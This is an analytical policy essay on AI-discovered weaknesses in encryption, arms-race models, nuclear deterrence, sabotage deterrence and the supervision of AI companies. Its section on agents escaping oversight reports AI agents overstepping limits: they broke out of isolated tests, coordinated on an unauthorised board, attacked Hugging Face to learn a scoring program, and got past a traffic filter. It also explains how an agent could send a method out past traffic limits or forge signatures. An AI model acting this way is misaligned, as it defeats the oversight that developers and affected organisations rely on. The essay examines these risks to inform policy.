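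If an AI system had broken RSA, rivals might conclude that its owner was far ahead in AI generally, and they might fear that more than losing their secrets. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the fear that AI could improve itself so fast that one state gains a decisive advantage over all others. A break would make this fear more credible, although skill in mathematics might not carry over to weapons or industry. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that any lead would be temporary because digital technologies are easy to copy.

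More AI would help more against a mathematical break than it did against earlier kinds of codebreaking. According to Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security* (2025), researchers at the US weapons laboratory estimate that a team might need a year and millions of dollars to develop a new cryptographic method. AI agents could try tens of thousands of variations for a few hundred dollars. Most would fail, and the attack on HAWK cost about $100,000, but a state could easily afford that. A state with enough chips and electricity could look for the same attack or test its replacement encryption for flaws, though it could not recover secrets that its rival had already read.

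Nobody is known to have cut safety precautions because of a break in encryption, so the evidence for this step is indirect. Rendall and colleagues cite the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race, but that promise was not about encryption. They also write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

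The research institute RAND suggests that the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. The comparison holds if each country would gain by speeding up even when the other slowed down. If both came to see fast development as more dangerous than coming second, each would prefer to slow down as long as the other did too.

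### Four kinds of competition

A secret break could start or speed up four different races, which do not carry the same dangers.

| Race | Why a state would join it | Main danger to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To find a break | To read or forge rivals' messages | They lose secrets |
| To store traffic | To read it once a break exists | They lose old secrets later |
| To replace encryption | To keep its own messages private | Little, apart from less intelligence about the state |
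| To build stronger AI | To find breaks, and for many other purposes | An accident could harm everyone |

States were already competing to break encryption before AI became useful for it. The Boston Globe's *The race to save our secrets from the computers of the future* (2023) reported that China, Russia and the United States were racing to build quantum computers to do this, but that secrecy made it hard to know who was ahead. It also cited current and former US intelligence officials who believed that China was probably already storing encrypted data. An article in the defence policy publication War on the Rocks describes the shared goal of US quantum efforts as being first, "before China".

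Replacing encryption makes finding a break or storing traffic less worthwhile. In a summary in the Munk School's *Research Articles Archive*, Lindsay calls the quantum threat a "self-denying prophesy" because the more credible it seems, the harder people work to counter it. But a state that replaces its encryption in a hurry can also alarm rivals, who may guess that it has found a break itself. The NSA's guidance of 2 December 2026 prompted such guesses.

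A race to build stronger AI is the hardest kind to contain. The models that attacked HAWK and AES were general-purpose systems. A state that wanted such a model only to protect its messages would also gain many other abilities, and its rivals could not easily tell how it meant to use them.

### A model of racing and safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

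Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e = 0, it doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. By going just below that level, it wins and gets an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

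s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. If it were more careful than this, the follower would cut its own precautions and overtake the leader.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.6. Winning would be worth nearly 0.6 to the follower, while losing would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With the same lead and enmity of 0.2, the safety level is 1, so the leader takes every precaution and there is no risk. The table shows the risk for other values.

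| Lead | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

In this model, news of a secret break could raise or lower the risk. If the news showed that the leader was further ahead than people had thought, the risk would fall, because the follower would have less hope of overtaking and the leader could be more careful. If the news made the leader's victory look more threatening, enmity would rise. At a lead of 0.2, an increase in enmity from 0.2 to 0.5 would raise the risk from zero to 60%, and the lead would have to grow to 0.5 to bring the risk back to zero.

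Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. Suppose two teams in their model have an enmity of 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 2. The risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. At low enmity, however, teams can be safer knowing one another's capabilities than knowing only their own.

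The model may not favour keeping a break secret, because it does not cover a team that wrongly believes its rival has made a breakthrough, as a foreign government might have done in November 2026. Armstrong and colleagues also mention leaving out vague information, unequal enmity, uncertainty about safety levels and gradual changes over time.

The model omits the build-up that defines an arms race, since each team's capability is fixed from the start. A team can't spend more money to catch up, steal a rival's work or make an agreement. The competition also ends when one team wins the only prize, whereas a government whose encryption failed could adopt a new method and keep competing. Nobody has measured a real lead or real enmity on the model's scales, so it is useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk, not for forecasting its size.

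### How a break differs from a nuclear weapon

The Los Alamos researchers compare the disruption they expect from AI to the early nuclear age, when states had to create new institutions to manage atomic weapons. As with the atomic bomb, a rival might discover a break in encryption first and gain a military advantage, but the two have little else in common.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Secret break of public-key encryption |
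| --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | Factories, tests and missiles leave signs | May leave no sign |
| Ease of copying | Needs a design and nuclear material | Needs the method and enough computing power |
| Destructive effect | Can kill millions of people within hours | None directly, though forged orders or software could cause damage |
| Defence | No reliable defence against a large attack | New encryption, though it takes years to install |
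| Length of the advantage | The weapons stay useful after rivals get their own | Ends for new messages when the victim changes its encryption |

In 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test within days. A state has no similar way to detect another state's new factoring method. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may form very different views of who is ahead.

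Soviet spies stole details of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium before it could build one. A spy who stole a fast factoring method could use it the same day if it needed little computing time on ordinary computers.

The advantage from a break fades as the victim replaces its encryption. States have no comparable way to make their cities immune to nuclear weapons. But a secret break can do damage for years before the victim knows it needs a defence.

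Nuclear deterrence also requires openness. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, a nuclear threat is credible only if a state can clearly communicate its ability and resolve to carry it out. A state can show a rival its missiles without making them useless, but if it demonstrated a break, the rival would start replacing its encryption. Two states with the same break also could not easily deter each other from using it, because each would gain by reading the other's messages whatever the other did.

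### Confidence in nuclear forces

A break would be far more dangerous if it made a state doubt that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. This ability, which strategists call second-strike capability, depends on leaders being able to reach their surviving forces. US leaders would do this through a command system that links nuclear forces to the president's authority and relies partly on equipment in space (Dunnmon, 2016).

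*Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, lists several ways hackers could interfere with such a system. They could disrupt the sensors that warn of an attack, block a launch order or find a hidden route into the computers that control missiles.

A break of public-key encryption would help with some of these attacks. Hackers could forge signatures on software updates or steal passwords from messages between suppliers. They could also read ordinary military traffic that reveals when submarines leave port. But they would still need access to the right computers, and a break would not decrypt links protected by AES with keys delivered by courier. Outsiders don't know how much each state's nuclear command depends on public-key methods. *Nuclear security at risk*, from the Indian think tank ORF, overstates the threat when it says that quantum computers could factor large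 numbers in seconds. Published estimates for quantum computer designs range from minutes to months per key.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would pay. Let p be the chance of disabling the rival's forces before they can retaliate, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the strike itself. An attacker breaks even if the gain from success is

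(I + (1 − p) × D)/p.

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If the attacker has a 10% chance of preventing retaliation, the gain must exceed 910 for the strike to be worthwhile. At 50% it must exceed only 102, and at 90% only about 12. A state that believed it could block a rival's launch orders might therefore find a first strike much more attractive. The paper contrasts this with an AI race, where it assumes the loser cannot retaliate. A state that had lost only its encryption would still have its nuclear weapons.

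Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that cyber operations against nuclear forces or their command systems can undermine deterrence in a crisis and make war more likely. An attacker who has secretly entered the system expects the rival to fail but can't reveal the access without losing it, so the rival still expects its forces to work. If one side believes it has a 70% chance of winning a confrontation and the other thinks its own chance is 60%, at least one is wrong, but neither may back down. The Nautilus Institute notes that such operations give states an incentive to misrepresent the balance of power.

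Fear of an attack could be dangerous even if no attack occurs. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* describes Russia as acutely worried about interference with its nuclear systems and China as especially vulnerable because its arsenal is limited. It says the United States is highly unlikely to be able or willing to use hacking to prepare a disarming first strike. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to launch in a crisis.

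New encryption could reduce the danger without removing the fear. According to another CSIS paper, countries could find it difficult to show rivals that they use techniques such as post-quantum encryption for nuclear command, because they would have to reveal details about systems they normally keep secret.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states could deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate.

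Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would fear a rival with the only superintelligence because it could dominate all the others. Other states could not rely on its promise to use the system peacefully, and they might also expect it to lose control of the system. They would therefore sabotage its project before it succeeded, and a state that foresaw this would have less reason to try to build superintelligence. Sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and attacks on other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what would trigger such actions, allow inspections and build data centres far from cities.

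In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM against critics who judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, which they compare to US efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike or know who launched one.

The saboteur still has to know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI can advance in many small steps. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that spies who count chips and data centres may overlook a better algorithm. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model that surprised US officials and developers in January 2025. A state that misread a rival's progress might attack a harmless project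 or miss a dangerous one.

The proposal's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts this process takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact trigger. US generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested this by shutting down the US power grid. However, automated research inside a company may be harder to notice than a blackout.

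Inspections would help, but *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of advanced AI, argues that the plan for obtaining them is circular. States would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, yet they would need inspections to know which projects to threaten.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model, and chips spread across many places are hard to destroy. Stuxnet, a program that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. In MIRI's experience with AI war games, sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither. Researchers at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much if it is forced to halt its project as it does if the project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

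Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection, and if it rejected inspections, rivals would have stronger evidence of its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage could slow a race, but it gives less reason to expect that the threat would prevent one.

The threat could also lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer to risk American dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

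Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race itself, since a frightened state might attack whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. They are right that rejecting MAIM would not remove the motive to attack. But they also want attitudes to become "more accepting" of efforts to disrupt superintelligence projects, which could make an attack based on a mistake easier to justify.

Critics also question whether the leader would gain enough to make sabotage worthwhile. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was then about six months behind the United States, and they expected it to be able to steal leading models. A defender of the plan replied in the comments below their article that if AI research sped up sharply, a lead of a few months could become a large gap in ability. Who is right depends on how fast automated research would go, which nobody can yet show.

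### Whether sabotage could deter a secret break

MAIM was designed for large AI projects. A mathematical attack on encryption would be much harder to target. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify with an existing model. From outside the building, such work would look like any other use of AI. A rival could threaten to bomb a data centre where it suspected codebreaking, but it would have no reliable sign that codebreaking was happening there.

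Sabotage would also come too late once somebody had found the attack. A project to build superintelligence needs its chips until it is finished, and probably afterwards, so destroying them could set it back. But if someone destroyed the data centre used to find a new factoring method, the people who found it would still know the method and could keep copies elsewhere.

The threat would be stronger if the attack needed rare equipment. Saboteurs might disable a large quantum computer or delay delivery of its parts. An attack that needed thousands of chips running for months to break each key would be vulnerable too, although the attacker could move the work to other data centres. The Möbius Bridge and the lattice algorithm show that discovering an attack can require far less equipment than carrying it out.

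States that acted only on MAIM's main trigger, fully automated AI research, would not prevent such discoveries, because models had already found new attacks on cryptography by mid-2026 without it. To prevent them, states would have to restrict AI systems well below superintelligence. MIRI suggests drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because other states can monitor those more easily. This would slow the search for new breaks but could not remove one that already existed.

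States could instead try to deter rivals from using a break. Threats of punishment may work against an attacker who forges software updates to shut down a power grid, because the victim would notice the damage and might identify the culprit. Threats would do little against an eavesdropper who decrypts recorded traffic and leaves no trace. States have also long spied on one another without treating it as a reason for war, so a threat to bomb a data centre over eavesdropping would be hard to believe.

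A rival might try to steal the attack rather than destroy it. The defender of MAIM who answered Wildeford and Delaney counted stealing a model as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between states. If a rival stole a secret break, the owner would lose its monopoly, but both states could read other countries' messages and would have a reason to keep the break secret.

RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that depend less on catching a rival in time. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled military threats, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals. For encryption,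 resilience would mean replacing vulnerable methods before anyone proves that a break exists. This would protect new messages against a break in the old methods, whoever held it, and give a government less reason to respond to a rumour of a break by building AI faster.

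## AI companies, governments and supervision in 2026

Other states know that OpenAI and Anthropic have found weaknesses in encryption now in use, but most don't know which methods the weaknesses affect. How those states respond depends partly on whether they could soon find the same weaknesses, and partly on who supervises the companies and AI systems that have already found them.

### Who could find a break first

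The leading US laboratories have the strongest public record. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in public-key encryption, and Google DeepMind's agents improved the attacks on 1,024-bit RSA. In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic point out that the weaknesses "have always existed" and that there are laboratories outside the United States too. Only the difficulty of the mathematics prevents others from finding the same weaknesses.

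In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and Chinese developers make several of the strongest. Anthropic sent HAWK's designers its attack on the scheme in June. If the same lag applies, an open-weight model could find a similar attack between October 2026 and January 2027.

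But the institute measured only cyber tasks, and the lag in cryptanalysis could be longer or shorter. It is probably longer for the weaknesses of 5 December, because the companies found them with unreleased models, which may be well ahead of the closed models in the comparison. CryptanalysisBench, however, suggests the lag could be shorter. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, broke as many of the hard versions of the benchmark's less-studied schemes as GPT-5.5 did, and half as many as Mythos 5.

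Safeguards kept some newer closed models out of that benchmark, but people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards. An open-weight model may therefore be more useful than a stronger closed one to an outsider looking for attacks. The average lag is also a poor guide to when a weaker model might make a single discovery, because it can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

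Chinese AI models have helped researchers find flaws in proposed encryption standards. China opened an international competition for its own standards in February 2025, and in September 2026 it published 119 proposals for researchers to attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers at universities in Finland and China collected 556 findings in the first two months. They credited Chinese models with helping to discover 63 of these, 25 of them critical. Z.AI's model accounted for 56 of the 63. The proposals are experimental, and some of the flaws are in their software rather than their mathematics, so the findings are little evidence that Chinese models could find a weakness in RSA or elliptic curves.

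Intelligence agencies' progress is harder to judge because they publish so little. GCHQ discovered public-key encryption years before researchers outside the agency did, but kept it secret. The NSA has spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards and keeps the results secret, according to a New York Times report cited in Cornelißen (2026), *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* ("NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic for a research pause").

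The National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's cyber security arm, learned of the American discovery through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's technology chief, called the discovery new and valid. This suggests that GCHQ had not already found it, though an agency that had been using the weakness would be unlikely to admit it.

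Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a Cornell professor and CIRG member, told Shao (2026, *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems*) that Anthropic's lattice papers contain algorithmic ideas that cryptographers had not been aware of. Because the papers are published, any laboratory can now build on those ideas, which helps those that are behind.

Keeping an attack secret gives its finder a lead, but perhaps not a long one. Suppose two rival teams each had a 5% chance per month of finding the same weakness. The chance that at least one succeeds would be about 51% after seven months and over 99% by the end of 2030, the deadline for new key agreement in the most important US government systems. Even at 1% per month, it would reach 63% by then. Nobody knows the real rates, but OpenAI and Anthropic are acting as if they have little time. Both have brought forward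 the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare has also brought its target forward, from 2029 to 2027, according to Cornelißen.

### Agents that escape oversight

"Unsupervised" can mean that AI agents act without effective human oversight, or that a company or agency acts without outside scrutiny. A company could monitor everything its agents did while nobody outside knew what the company was doing.

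In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running in an environment meant to be isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

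The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Other incidents were similar. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its network traffic and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

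None of these agents is known to have used a new method for breaking encryption. If agents had found one before they escaped, the damage would have been harder to undo. A company can shut down its agents and a victim can replace stolen passwords, but nobody can make a mathematical method secret again once it has spread. A description of the method might fill ten pages, or about 30 kilobytes, while the adjustable numbers of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes, about ten million times as much. A limit on outgoing traffic could therefore stop a thief from copying the model without stopping an agent from sending out the method. An agent might even include the whole method in a single question to an outside chatbot, and it would then be stored on another company's computers.

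AI agents could also use the break to forge digital signatures, letting them pass off their own programs as trusted updates or pose as authorised users. This would work only against systems that relied on the broken method, and only if the agent had enough computing power. If each key cost millions of dollars to break, an agent could hardly use that much computing time without anyone noticing.

Supervisors might also fail to realise what their agents had found. Checking Mythos's attack on seven-round AES took nearly a month. If an attack on RSA took as long to check, the method would be in logs and messages all that time before anyone knew how carefully to protect them. A cautious company would treat a promising attack as real until somebody refuted it.

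It would also run such searches on computers with no outside connection. The research could still continue, since the agents that attacked HAWK were able to consult published papers from within an isolated environment. But OpenAI believed in July that its agents were isolated, so someone who didn't build the environment should test its isolation.

According to Cornelißen, OpenAI had reportedly separated its cryptography research from the rest of the company before the NSA approached it. Both companies say they have since restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The Greek news site To Thema Online mentions a Financial Times report on gaps in how both companies protect their models against state espionage. Spies who stole the notes could use the attack at once, without repeating the search for it as they would have to with a stolen model.

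### Who knows about the weaknesses

The two companies and the US government have decided together what to tell everyone else. The table shows what different groups were publicly known to have learned by early December.

| Group | What it had learned |
| --- | --- |
| US government | The weaknesses themselves, which both companies say they reported promptly |
| Britain's cyber agency | At least that the discovery is new and valid |
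| EU governments | Only partial information |
| The public | That the weaknesses affect some methods in use but not the newer standards |

European officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information, according to a Politico article relayed by Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"* ("Americans keep the European Union 'in the dark'"). Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the University of Leuven, expected Europe to receive the crucial information only after a delay, which he called very problematic. Even Britain, a close US intelligence partner, told those asking who had made the discovery to contact the NSA.

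The companies had given the US government early notice before. In July, Anthropic gave it and some industry partners advance copies of the HAWK and AES results. Those results endangered nobody, but Anthropic also asked how researchers should respond if a model found an attack that immediately affected real systems. It wrote that the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. The statement of 5 December describes close consultation with the government but doesn't mention any independent cryptographers checking the new weaknesses, as CIRG's members checked the lattice algorithm.

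The New York Times and the Financial Times reported that, before its public warning of 2 December, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. According to the New York Times, the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in close coordination with it. Cornelißen writes that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the reports by 4 December. Keeping the team small lowers the risk of a leak, but the US government is not a neutral supervisor, because the NSA both protects American communications and reads foreign ones.

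The request could have been meant to protect the public, since somebody could leak or steal each new attack. It could also have been meant to keep new attacks for the NSA's own use. The agency's public call for new encryption is some evidence that it wanted to protect the public, because the weaknesses will become less useful for spying as more systems adopt that encryption. However, the NSA may still be able to read traffic it has already stored, and other countries may take much longer to migrate.

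Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) interprets the companies' joint statement as a sign that they are still testing their models on encryption. The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that adversaries would make similar discoveries even if legitimate research slowed down.

Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This makes misuse harder, but it could also prevent independent cryptographers from using the strongest models to test the standards that governments want everyone to adopt. Those cryptographers would then have to trust the companies' own reports or use open-weight models. The companies could give access to vetted outsiders, preferably chosen by someone other than the companies or the NSA.

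### What the White House accord can do

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

An external auditor could check who had access to a secret attack and whether the company recorded every use. The auditor would need cryptographers to judge how dangerous the attack was, and permission to report problems to someone outside the company, preferably someone who would gain nothing from keeping the attack secret.

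Caputo and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, invoked the accord on 5 December, saying that AI companies had promised to act responsibly and "in the best interest of the American people and the world". Clayton also chairs the administration's "SI Force", which deals with superintelligence, so he helps lead AI policy while overseeing intelligence agencies that could benefit from a break in public-key encryption. The interests of Americans and the rest of the world would differ if the government wanted to use a break against foreign systems.

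Lawmakers could provide more independent scrutiny. Two members of Congress requested a classified briefing, and Bill Wright, who handles government affairs at the technology company Everpure, told MeriTalk that their request pointed to a need for a formal government process to evaluate, disclose and respond to weaknesses found with AI. In Britain, the chair of Parliament's technology committee called for urgent regulation, according to PoliticsHome's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026). Regulation could require companies to report a break to a body that does not also spy on other countries.

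### Signs of racing

Trump has refused to slow AI development. In September he vowed never to "stifle" it, the Associated Press reported, and said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The 2 December joint statement from the NSA and two other US bodies commits the administration to continued American leadership in "super intelligence". It also calls the widespread use of such AI inevitable, including by criminals and adversaries, and a government that expects its rivals to get a capability regardless has little reason to wait for them.

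In a September article, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, described the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen did not say that anyone had used the models against China. His article shows that China's intelligence leadership already saw them as a threat, but it is not evidence of a race over encryption, because his examples concerned software flaws and malware and he wrote before the December disclosures.

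China's separate encryption standards could further tempt governments to keep breaks secret. When two states use the same methods, each has a reason to disclose an attack, because its own citizens are exposed too. If China moves to its own methods, the United States could keep an attack on them secret without endangering most Americans, and China could do the same with an attack on ML-KEM. But separate standards would also make a single mathematical discovery less likely to expose both countries.

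### Signs of restraint

OpenAI stopped some of its work after its agents escaped. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning used to prepare its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After one of its agents queried an outside chatbot in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when confident it had added enough safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

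These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes accept delays and lost sales for the sake of safety. However, OpenAI acted on its own, and only after agents had escaped control. Discoveries in cryptography did not prompt the pauses. Because OpenAI and Anthropic won't say exactly when they found the weaknesses, outsiders can't tell whether the pauses delayed any of the cryptography work.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that they coordinate how fast they develop AI, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to set a pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide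 slowdown was unnecessary.

The evaluators could learn of an encryption break early, because they would work where the models run. They could also check a company's claim that it had told the right people. But the companies have promised only to let the evaluators in, and have not agreed on a common pace of development. Such an agreement would matter more for a race, because a company that slows down alone risks letting a rival overtake it.

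The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If American AI agents attacked a Chinese bank by accident, Washington could use the channel to explain the mistake before Beijing treated the attack as deliberate. The channel would be less useful for calming fears that the United States had secretly broken public-key encryption, because Beijing couldn't check an American denial.

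The United States could instead use the channel to tell China which methods to replace. Both countries would benefit from preventing a panic in world banking, but American agencies would lose access to Chinese messages. There is no public evidence that the United States has done this.

Cooperation among American companies has gone further. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the government's call to adopt the newer standards quickly. That week, AI companies also held talks with the US government about coordinated control of AI, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* ("OpenAI and Anthropic speed up safeguards against misuse of their AI systems"). LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* reports that the British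 prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put limits on AI at the top of the agenda when Britain hosts the G20 in 2027.

Since 2 December, most of the visible response has been defensive, with governments and companies trying to replace existing encryption faster. Outsiders would not be able to tell if a state had responded by secretly searching for the same weaknesses.

### Whether supervision would prevent a race

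Better oversight of AI agents would make accidents and leaks less likely, which is reason enough to have it. But it would do little to reassure other states, because if a company's agents never leaked anything, the company and its government could keep a break in public-key encryption secret for longer.

Supervision by one government has a similar drawback. If OpenAI and Anthropic did all their cryptography work under NSA supervision, fewer criminals and foreign spies might obtain the results. But China would have more reason to assume that the NSA was using the results, and European governments would still depend on what the US government chose to share. This kind of supervision mainly affects who has the advantage, and it could make a race more likely, because a rival that expects to stay behind permanently has a stronger motive to build its own models.

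Supervision would discourage a race more if it also limited how long anyone could exploit a break. For example, the companies could agree to name the affected methods to several governments at the same time and to announce a date for telling the public. Mid-2027 would be a natural date, because OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish changing the encryption on their own systems by then, and browser makers and large websites could have changed much of theirs.

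Embedded evaluators from more than one country could confirm that the companies kept to the schedule, but not that an intelligence agency had stopped using what it had learned. The schedule would also leave owners of slow-to-update equipment exposed, and the United States would lose intelligence that it might otherwise collect for years. The US government may reject the schedule for these reasons. Other states could then protect themselves by replacing their encryption without waiting for the details, but those that also want to read American messages would have a strong reason to look for the weaknesses themselves.
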